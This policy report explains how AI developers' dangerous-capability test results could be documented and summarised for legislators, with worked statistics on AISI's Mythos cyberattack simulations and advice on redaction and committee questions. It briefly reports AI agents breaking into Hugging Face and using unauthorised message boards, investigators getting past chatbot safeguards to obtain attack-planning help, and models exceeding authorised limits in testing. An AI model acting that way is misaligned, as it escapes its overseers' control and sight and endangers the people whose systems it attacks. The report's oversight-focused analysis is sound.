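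STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM covers only question-based tests in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or AI self-improvement.

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the authors scored the report independently, then all three settled disagreements in a meeting, by majority vote if necessary. Only one author initially assessed the Gemini report. The companies' safety teams could comment on the scores before they became final.

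The comparison of all three reports covered 23 criteria. At least one report fully satisfied eight of them, and at least one partly satisfied another eight. None met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

Individual tests were reported less completely than this combined total suggests. The best-reported tests met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria in OpenAI's report, 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google's. The companies left out different information even when they used versions of the same test. For the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google gave confidence intervals and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, so each company could have filled its gap by following a competitor's example.

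All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably score some items differently. The reports were also published before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, which suggests typical reporting at the time was worse. The study does not show how the cards of 2026 would score, but an aide could apply the same checklist to a new card.

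### Testing conditions, dates and unreported tests

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, which a developer could include in a system card. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The paper also recommends that evaluators specify when their findings will become obsolete, for instance after substantial further training. None of the 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 that Staufer and colleagues examined did so.

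*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that collects published results and flags missing information, so developers do not have to fill in another form. The tool shows who reported each score, whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Researchers can see the technical settings, and policy readers get a plain-language summary of the same record with its main caveat.

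Ghosh and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 showed differences above the tool's 5% threshold. Different test settings or chance could explain some of these differences, and automatic data collection may have lost some of the missing settings. The figures also cover AI tests in general, and independent reporting was more common for safety tests than for most others.

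A tool that draws on published results cannot reveal a test the developer never published. Suppose a model stays below a danger threshold in only 30% of runs. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would have an 83% chance of reporting a result below the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues leave plans and pilot runs to separate systems where testers register in advance what they intend to do. None of the 635 tests in their collection had a link to a registered plan.

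Developers could address this by giving a regulator or another independent body a dated list of planned tests. The final report would then account for every test on the list, including abandoned tests, and identify any added later. If a developer cannot publish a result for security reasons, it can still disclose that it ran the test and how much weight it gave the result.

A committee will also want to know who saw the results and when. STREAM requires the report to state how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. In one example answer, the testing team finishes its work on 23 December, discusses the findings for two weeks in January, and sends its recommendation to the company's leaders before a release on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues note that in some past releases, teams had only hours or days. A developer could add a short log showing when each main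 result arrived and which executives received it. The report should also mention any serious disagreement about what the results meant, because otherwise a contested judgment can look unanimous.

### How to describe an external evaluation

Companies often name their external evaluators but seldom describe the terms of the work. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, 7 of 20 reports described the evaluators' access or resources. Only 3 covered matters such as evaluator selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly concerned the people who provided human comparison scores. The sample included reports by both external evaluators and developers, so both need to disclose more.

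The description of access should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the evaluators could see its reasoning and weights or only its answers. Finding nothing dangerous in a heavily safeguarded model does not show that the underlying model is harmless. The report should also give the start and end dates, the number of working days, and any change of version during that period. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the work was as brief as SecureBio's four days with Astra.

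The report should disclose any fee the evaluator received, who paid it, and whether any of it depended on the findings or on the model being released. Unpaid evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, as METR has acknowledged about itself.

Readers also need to know whether the evaluators were free to publish. Staufer and colleagues mention that non-disclosure agreements can hinder even an internal review of an evaluator's work. If an evaluator says nothing in public, it may have found nothing worrying, or its contract may prevent it from speaking. The developer should therefore disclose whether it could delay, edit or block the evaluator's report, whether it did so, and whether the evaluator may answer questions from a legislature.

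All of this fits in a short paragraph. For the release on 30 June 2027 in the earlier calendar, an entry might read:

> The evaluator tested the release candidate, with and without safeguards, from 19 May to 16 June 2027 (20 working days). It could see the model's reasoning but not its weights. We paid a fixed fee of $200,000, which did not depend on the findings. We could ask for cuts only on security grounds, and asked for two. The evaluator may publish its own report and testify to legislatures.

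### When detail could help an attacker

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A question about modifying a pathogen may contain useful information, and a good answer almost certainly does. An account of the most effective jailbreaks could help people use them. Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because the questions may end up in later models' training data.

But most of what a reader needs poses no such danger. An attacker learns little from the number of questions, the model version, the confidence interval or the fee paid to an evaluator. For the sensitive parts, a developer can describe the type of test and its result without publishing the questions. It could report, for example, that a version of the model without safeguards correctly answered 62% of 80 short questions on laboratory troubleshooting, that specialists averaged 55%, and that virologists outside the company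 wrote the questions.

STREAM also accepts a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. One example omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but keeps the structure of the task, and notes that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. If that would still reveal too much, the developer can show the full material to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement about it. The statement should specify what the body examined, because readers could not tell from a general endorsement whether anyone had checked the elicitation.

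Bowen and colleagues would accept less public detail where precise results are sensitive. At a minimum, the company would say whether the model crossed each threshold and give the details to a government institute, which would write a public summary. This protects more information but hides how close the model came to each threshold. If the threshold were 60%, scores of 20% and 59% would both be reported as "below", although a legislator would have good reason to treat them differently. Reporting scores in ten-point bands would reveal most of that difference while keeping the exact figure private.

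## Writing the results for legislators

A report detailed enough for outsiders to check will be too long for most legislators to read. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) note in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* that most state policymakers in earlier research said they were more likely to skim information than to read a full report. If the developer does not write a summary, a journalist, a lobbyist or a hurried aide will, and a summary can mislead even when all its numbers are correct.

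Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, treats system cards as translations of technical evidence into public claims. The best cards let readers follow how a test result became a risk classification, while weaker ones use such fluent safety language that readers lose sight of the evidence's limits. A page for legislators is a second translation, which could obscure those limits again.

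### One document in three layers

A developer can reduce this risk by writing the summary and the full report as parts of one document.

| Layer | Length | Main reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Findings and decisions** | One page | Legislator | Three to five findings, each with its main limit; what the company decided and who decided it; any decision the committee faces |
| **Brief** | Four to six pages | Committee aide | For each finding, the test, the number of attempts, the result and its uncertainty, the safeguards in place, and any evidence pointing the other way |
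| **Full report** | As long as necessary | Outside expert | Everything an expert needs to check the tests |

Every sentence on the first page should be traceable to a passage in the full report. The simplest method is to number the findings, use the same numbers in the brief, and have each paragraph of the brief cite a section of the full report. Before publication, someone who did not write the page should look up the source for each sentence and confirm that it supports the claim as strongly as the page states it. If the writer cannot find a source for a sentence, they should cut it.

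This check does not catch omissions. A page on GPT-6 Astra could correctly report that OpenAI had found the model to be at its Critical level for hacking, but leave out that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The checker therefore also has to list every result in the full report that crossed a threshold or conflicts with a main conclusion, and make sure the first page reflects each one.

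The wording of each finding should fit the type of evidence. Samadi points out that a benchmark score supports a claim about performance on a specified task. When testers find a weakness by attacking a model, they prove that it exists but learn little about how common such weaknesses are. A statement that a safety board reviewed the release shows that the company followed a process, but not whether the board did its work well. Reporting all of these on the first page as "the model passed" would hide the differences.

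Samadi also observes that OpenAI has moved its cards from fixed documents to web pages it can update, which are easier to navigate but harder to cite reliably. The first page should therefore refer to a dated copy of the full report. When the developer corrects a figure, it can use the numbering to find the sentences in the shorter layers that must also change. A classified version can use the same structure, though fewer people can check it.

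### A worked example: 3 of 10 and 6 of 10

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

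Ten attempts are a small sample of what a model would do over hundreds. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a version that works well for small samples, includes every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to about 60%.

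| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| **0 of 10** | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| **3 of 10** (Mythos Preview, first version) | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| **6 of 10** (newer version) | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| **30 of 100** | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| **60 of 100** | 60% | 50% to 69% |

If testers repeated a ten-attempt experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation in those attempts. It doesn't show whether the simulation resembles a real network, or whether a more skilled operator would get more out of the model.

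The intervals for the two versions overlap between 31% and 60%, so both could have the same underlying success rate. Overlap alone is not enough to tell whether the rates differ, but a direct comparison also finds no clear evidence of a difference. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 30% and 60%.

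Other evidence suggests that the newer version is better. It completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the first version had failed to finish, and AISI describes its results as stronger overall. The model probably improved, but ten attempts are too few to measure by how much.

Even if the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, the newer version would not necessarily be twice as dangerous. An attacker who could make only one attempt would succeed twice as often with it. But an attacker who could try five times without anyone noticing would succeed at least once 83% of the time with the older version and 99% of the time with the newer one. The danger also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards apply, and which networks they attack. In the simulation, the network had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the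 network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged only about 18. The overall average makes it sound as if the model usually got two-thirds of the way.

A bad summary of these results might read:

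> Government tests show that the new Claude Mythos is twice as dangerous as the old one and can take over a company's network 60% of the time.

Both figures come from real results, but the sentence treats a success rate as a measure of danger and a simulation as a company. It also hides the number of attempts. A better version would be:

> In UK government tests on a simulated company network with no active defenders, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure how much the model had improved.

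The second sentence is longer, but a legislator can repeat it in a debate without having to withdraw it later. The intervals, the starting access and the result on Cooling Tower can go in the brief. AISI is similarly careful when it reports how long a task a model can handle. It says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, under a stated computing limit and only for tasks similar to those in the test.

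### Common distortions

Two headlines about Mythos show how easily a limit can be left out. In April, The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* included the qualification "weakly defended". When the newer version's results appeared, the same outlet ran *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* simulations from the British agency. That headline is accurate, but few readers would guess that "all" meant two simulations, neither of which had active defenders.

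The table gives four other distortions that a committee is likely to meet.

| What happened | Distorted summary | Accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not finish one group of tests on GPT-6 Astra | "AISI found no evidence of risk in this area" | "AISI did not complete its tests in this area" |
| Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time | "The model can do 73% of an expert hacker's work" | "The model solved 73% of attempts at isolated expert-level exercises" |
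| OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level | "Astra poses a critical risk under California law" | "Astra reached the higher of two thresholds that OpenAI sets for itself" |
| GPT-5.5 did not always solve one long hacking task within a computing limit | "The task is beyond GPT-5.5" | "GPT-5.5 solved the task every time when AISI removed the limit" |

"No evidence of risk" can mean that nobody looked, that testers looked briefly and found nothing, or that thorough tests showed the risk is unlikely. Writers should use the phrase only for thorough tests. Even then, they should give the number of attempts, because a model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 28%.

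The 73% figure comes from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests one skill in isolation. A real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines, which is why AISI built the longer simulations. The model that solved 73% of the expert exercises finished the 32-step attack in only 30% of its attempts.

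The word "critical" is especially likely to confuse readers because companies and legislatures use it for different things. OpenAI's Critical level and Google's critical capability levels describe what a model can do, though the two companies define them differently. A "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 is an event that has already happened. Such an incident can occur without a model reaching a company's critical level, and vice versa. The writer should say whose category it is each time the word appears on the first page.

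Readers can also easily mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part of Cooling Tower and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. By May, the newer version had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A legislator told in April that AI models could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks. In the long simulations, performance was still rising when the models reached their computing limit, so AISI expects a higher limit to produce better results.

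Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, so those tasks cannot show how much more it could do. A summary should say that the model reached the top of the test's scale, because "100%" suggests that the test measured the model's full ability.

### Experiments on how legislators use evidence

Researchers have run several field experiments with serving legislators, though none concerned AI. The results suggest that short, well-timed explanations can change what legislators do, especially when they can ask questions.

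*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment with a bipartisan veterans' caucus in an American state legislature. Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives a fuller account, covering 76 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer randomly chose four of the bills for each legislator, and a caucus staffer explained them in a private meeting. A one-page printed summary of each bill set out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost, without asking for support. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The article describes this as a 60% increase, which is accurate, although "five percentage points" would sound more modest.

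The briefings could also reduce support for a bill. One bill had a drafting error, and legislators who had heard about the error were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is encouraging for anyone who has to deliver unwelcome test results, but it rests on one bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards. The briefings had little effect on legislators who were already unlikely to support a bill, so better information widened some divisions.

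A briefing can also reach people who did not attend. In an interview published as the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer reports that the office mates of briefed legislators also changed their behaviour. Many members will therefore hear about an AI evaluation from a colleague who read the first page. That colleague is more likely to pass on a limit of the evaluation if it is in the same sentence as the result.

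Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, reported a randomised trial with 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers on child and family policy. Staff in the supported offices explained what they needed to know, and the organisers then arranged meetings with small teams of suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research resources. Afterwards, the supported offices rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, and 23.3% more of them introduced bills containing research language. Crowley and colleagues found no difference in how much offices valued research for making specific decisions or for defending positions they already held.

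This suggests that a committee may use an evaluation mainly to understand what AI systems can do, even if it never cites the result in a law. But bills that mention research are not necessarily better. The trial also tested a whole programme of meetings, so it cannot show how much a written summary would achieve alone.

Scott and colleagues came closer to testing written summaries. During the pandemic, researchers emailed fact sheets of one or two pages to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and their staff, up to 75 times in a year. A control group of 1,016 legislators received none. The group that received fact sheets published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language, and 67% more that used technical terms such as the names of statistical methods, but 31% fewer posts about producing or sharing new research. The study measured only the language in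 the posts, so a legislator who repeated a fact sheet's vocabulary but misunderstood it would have counted as a success.

Legislators do not want every kind of information. In one experiment in Kalla (2018), *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, most state legislators showed no interest in learning what the public thought. Public opinion differs from technical evidence, but the result is a reason not to assume that legislators will read a page just because it is available.

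### How to express uncertainty

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a trial with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Some participants saw only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range or a general warning that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

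Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the general warning reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted it about as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to uncertainty in those figures. If the same is true of AI, members who favour regulation and members who oppose it should accept a range about equally.

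Readers did not notice uncertainty when the only sign of it was the word "estimated". Doubling the width of a range did not make the figure seem significantly less certain to them either. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers who saw results from development programmes were also relatively insensitive to confidence intervals, and changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad. If legislators react to AI tests in the same way, they may give a reassuring result more weight than it deserves.

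Printing "11% to 60%" on the first page is therefore unlikely to do much harm, but it may not help much. The page should give the counts and explain the consequence, for example that ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. The brief can then give the interval, preferably with both ends written out, because the "±" format lowered trust in one of the experiments. Intervals for AI tests are wide, but in that experiment even a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust when the central figure of 116,000 appeared beside it.

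*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later pair of studies, again found that unquantified warnings made information seem less trustworthy than ranges did. The researchers suggest that communicators avoid replacing a known range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure". People also differ in how they react to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier work, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as the opposite.

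Winning trust is also the wrong goal if the evidence is weak. Legislators should have less confidence in a rate based on ten attempts than in one based on a thousand, and a summary that prevents this has failed, even if it makes the developer look credible.

### How far the experiments apply to AI tests

The experiments with legislators support using a short format, a named person who can answer questions, and a source without an obvious stake in the outcome. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect. The veterans' bills in Zelizer's study were popular, and no group registered to lobby in that state represented veterans. Zelizer doubts that a one-page briefing would change a US senator's position on a prominent and divisive issue, and frontier AI has become one. The researchers in these experiments also had no product to sell, whereas most evaluation results come from the company that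 built the model.

The evidence also differs. Research on child welfare or public health can draw on many studies, and the fact sheets Scott and colleagues sent out summarised a body of work. A new AI model may have one result from one tester, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. There may be no settled finding to report, so the summary has to explain the particular test.

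None of these studies measured whether legislators understood the evidence correctly, which matters most here. A developer or committee can test this by giving the draft page to five or six aides who have not seen the report and asking them what the model did, under what conditions, and what the test left unknown. If two of them say the model can break into most companies, the page needs rewriting. Scott and colleagues used a related method to improve their emails, sending different versions to random groups and comparing how many people each version reached.

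### Who should write the summary

The developer can have a page ready on the day of release, and its staff know the tests better than anyone. But it wants to sell the model, which gives it some reason to choose flattering wording. Scott and colleagues cite research in which lawmakers trusted university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks, so lawmakers may well be wary of a company's account of its own product.

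A government testing institute can explain its own tests with authority and may have seen results that the public has not. AISI's account of Mythos Preview reads like a good brief. It gives the main result, explains how the simulation was easier than reality, and advises organisations that need to protect themselves. But an institute can vouch only for what it tested, and it depends on the developer for access. It also belongs to the executive, which a legislature is supposed to oversee. In the United States, staff at the federal testing centre have reportedly been under pressure to answer informally to the White House, which would give a committee reason to want a second account.

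A legislature's own research service has the strongest claim to independence. The Congressional Research Service works only for Congress and answers members' questions in confidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but generally not to private companies' records. It publishes long technology assessments and two-page explainers. In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for members of both Houses and has outside experts review them.

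These services are slower, and few of their staff have tested a frontier model. GAO's full assessments and POST's briefings usually take months, and a developer may release another model in that time. Hiring will not fix this quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and others warned that qualified people without ties to AI companies are hard to find. Congress once had a larger in-house source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

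| Writer | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Ready at release | Highest on its own tests | Lowest |
| **Government testing institute** | Days to weeks, if it had early access | High on the tests it ran | Independent of the company, but part of the executive |
| **Legislative research service** | Days for a short note, months for a full study | General scientific and legal knowledge, with some specialists | Highest |

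Checking a summary takes much less expertise than running a test. An analyst at a research service who understands basic statistics can follow the numbered findings into the full report, notice that "60% of the time" came from ten attempts, and ask the developer about any sentence without a source. The main practical benefit of the layered document is that a generalist can do this work in a day or two.

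The three could therefore share the job. The developer would write all three layers and send them to the committee in confidence a week before release. The institute would add a signed paragraph on the tests it ran and any it had no time to finish. The research service would check the first page against the full report and send the committee its own note, with any disagreement at the top. A week is short, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

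If the service cannot finish in time, the committee should still read the developer's page on release day and treat it as a company's account of its own product. A committee drafting a law can wait for the service's note, because a few weeks' delay matters less than a wrong number in the bill's findings.

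## Withheld material, closed briefings and committee questions

A developer cannot publish everything it knows about a dangerous ability, but it can usually tell a legislature more than it tells the public. The committee has to decide how much to rely on what it hears in private, and how to get an answer if the developer withholds something.

### Sorting results by sensitivity

Developers should decide separately who sees each detail of a test result, because some details are much more sensitive than others. If a model breaks into commercial software, the developer has a success rate, a list of products and working attack code. The success rate can go in the public report. The product names would help attackers until the makers fix the flaws, but a committee may need them to find out whether hospitals or power companies are exposed. Legislators don't need the code, but a testing body can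 run it to confirm the result.

| Who should receive it | Typical material | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | Tests run, model version, results, thresholds, the release decision, external evaluators and their terms | None; attackers and rivals gain little from it |
| **Legislators and cleared staff** | Products with unfixed flaws, gaps in the developer's own security, government uses of the model, relevant facts about unreleased models | Security, national security or trade secrecy |
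| **A testing body only** | Attack code, working jailbreaks, questions and answers about weapons | Misuse; every extra copy adds risk, and legislators can rely on the body's signed statement |

Trade secrecy can justify keeping material from competitors, but it is a weak reason to withhold it from a committee that can receive it in confidence. Claims of national security need more care. In the United States, only the government can classify information, and normally only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company therefore cannot withhold its own test results from a committee by calling them classified. Members of Congress may see classified material by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances.

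The Government Accountability Office (GAO) similarly published its conclusion but withheld its prompts and methods when it tested four AI products already on the market. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO did not name the products in its detailed findings. Naming them would have invited a ranking, which GAO agreed its small number of trials could not support.

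Sensitivity also changes with time. A developer can disclose product names once the makers have released fixes, so it should attach a review date to anything it withholds as sensitive.

### Good and bad redaction notes

State laws already require developers to describe and justify redactions, but leave room for very short explanations. A bad note might read:

> We have removed some sensitive information for security and commercial reasons.

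A reader cannot tell from this how much is missing, which of the two reasons applies, or whether the missing text would change the conclusion. A good note takes only a few more lines:

> We removed one table and two paragraphs from section 4.3 because they name three commercial products in which the model found flaws that the makers have not yet fixed. Attackers could use the names. A government testing institute has read the full text and agrees that the removed material does not alter our conclusion in section 4.1. We will review this redaction by 30 September 2027.

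In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave two reasons for redactions: the text might help people misuse AI, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It said an internal stress-testing team could read the full text, some external reviewers would be able to, and all of them would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is better than most redaction notes because someone other than the author checks the redactions. But readers can't tell from a general statement at the front of a report which reason applies to each redaction. Another Anthropic report lists "[Appendix redacted]" in its contents. That is enough for a contents list, but it would be a poor redaction note on its own because it gives neither the subject nor the reason.

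Developers should consider giving a shortened account of an incident before they withhold it entirely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review that Anthropic obtained from its own model, Claude, and published. According to the review, Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about model alignment, although it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but a committee that hasn't seen the withheld material can still ask the company whether it could describe what happened and leave out the sensitive details.

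### The closed briefings of April and May 2026

On 23 April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports, citing a committee aide, that the sessions covered the new models and their implications for critical infrastructure. They also touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

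The public learned the topics, the aide's general description and a few sentences from each company. The account doesn't include test results or the names of the staff who attended. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week, but even less is known about those.

Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing on 13 May, with a live demonstration of Mythos. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) relies on two unnamed people, one of them an aide. The aide stressed that federal agencies needed access to the best American models, and the other person mentioned discussions of computing power, safeguards and the risks to water systems. Neither gave a success rate or described any limits of the tests.

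Closed briefings provide unpublished detail and a chance to ask questions, and they can be held quickly. The April briefings came just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A demonstration at a closed briefing is a poor substitute for evaluation results. It shows that a model can do something once, under conditions the company chose, and committee members who watch it succeed may overestimate how often it would. Without a written record, members cannot later check whether the company described the model accurately, and outside experts who were not in the room cannot correct mistakes.

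Access is also uneven. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the May session. So did Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chair and senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Staff were due to brief Ramirez on the session. Committee Democrats were also asking for their own classified briefing, which suggests that the April sessions for staff had not met their needs.

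A committee can reduce these losses with little effort. Before the briefing, it can ask for the main claims in writing, with the number of attempts behind each one, and invite an external evaluator with the right clearance. Afterwards, it can publish the date, the attendees and the subjects covered, and offer absent members a second session. The company should also specify what members may repeat, since members who are unsure will either say nothing or disclose too much.

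### Checking a disclosure when it arrives

An aide should first save a dated copy of the report and confirm that it covers the model version the company is releasing. If the tests used an earlier version, the aide should look for an explanation of what changed. The aide should repeat this check for any corrected report.

The aide can then look for missing risk areas by comparing the contents page with the risks in the company's own safety framework and the four in the European Code of Practice (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation). The contents page of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has separate entries for two kinds of chemical and biological threat, for autonomy and for cyber. If a heading is missing, the developer may have covered the subject elsewhere or had a good reason not to test it, but it should be able to explain which.

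Comparing the release decision with the framework takes longer. The aide should list each condition in the framework in force on the release date that the test results triggered, then look for evidence that the company met it. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* does this for one release. It quotes Anthropic's policy on explaining how a significantly more capable model affects the company's last risk report. It then cites testimonials and Anthropic's own account to argue that some customers had Mythos Preview well before the announcement on 7 April. This is an allegation, and the dispute depends on whether limited customer access triggers the duty to explain. A committee could settle the facts by asking Anthropic when anyone outside the company first had access.

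External evaluators can tell the committee what they could not examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that they mainly examined activity from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The review did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour, one of the things senators most wanted to know.

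Legislators have described the limits of this review differently. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote that the investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had provided data on a single week. Both accounts could be true if the investigators had access to more data than they had time to study closely. The committee should ask the investigators how much data they received and how much they studied, preferably without the company present.

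### Questions to put in writing

Unlike a briefing, written questions create a record. Each question should cover one fact, and the company should either answer it or say that it declines. OpenAI replied to Casar's first letter by citing a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports. The talk and reports contained much information, but Casar listed nine matters he considered unanswered. A committee can discourage this kind of reply by asking the company to quote the passage that answers each question.

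The first, third and fourth questions below apply to any evaluation. The others adapt questions from the letters of Casar and Blumenthal so that a committee can use them for a routine disclosure.

| Question | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which model version did you test, and how does the released version differ? | Version names and dates, later changes, and the tests repeated after each change |
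| How did you classify the model under your framework? | The level in each risk area, the date, who decided, and when each required safeguard was in place |
| Which planned tests did you leave unfinished or unpublished? | A list with a reason for each, and the effect on the release decision |
| What have you redacted? | The place, kind of material and reason, and who outside the company has read it |
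| What did external evaluators request but not receive? | Each request, the reason for refusing it, and confirmation that the evaluators may answer the committee |
| How often in the past year did a model exceed its authorised limits in testing or internal use? | A count with dates, the definition used, and whom the company told about each case |
| Did leadership reject any safety recommendation about this release? | The recommendation, who made it, who rejected it and why |

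A company may reasonably give some of these answers in confidence. It should still give the committee a public version, so that other members and outside experts know which questions it has answered.

### The powers behind the questions

Any legislator can write to a company, but the company has no general legal duty to answer. Casar and colleagues wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 asking for the relevant logs, among other things. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company missed their 24 August deadline and provided only some of the information a week later. Ogles and Ramirez had asked for a briefing on 31 July, in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), but they set no deadline and listed no specific questions, so OpenAI could decide what would satisfy the request.

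A committee chair has more power to compel an answer to a letter than an individual member does. The chair can call a hearing and may be able to issue a subpoena, alone or with the agreement of others, depending on the committee's rules. Knowingly giving a false answer to an authorised committee investigation can also be a federal crime, though that law probably does not cover a reply to an individual member acting alone.

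| Legislature | What a committee can compel | Penalty for refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Congress** | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Up to a year in prison for contempt; a court may also order compliance | The minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |
| **UK House of Commons** | Attendance, papers and records | The House can find a person in contempt, but last imposed a fine in 1666 | Little practical sanction, and no power over people abroad |
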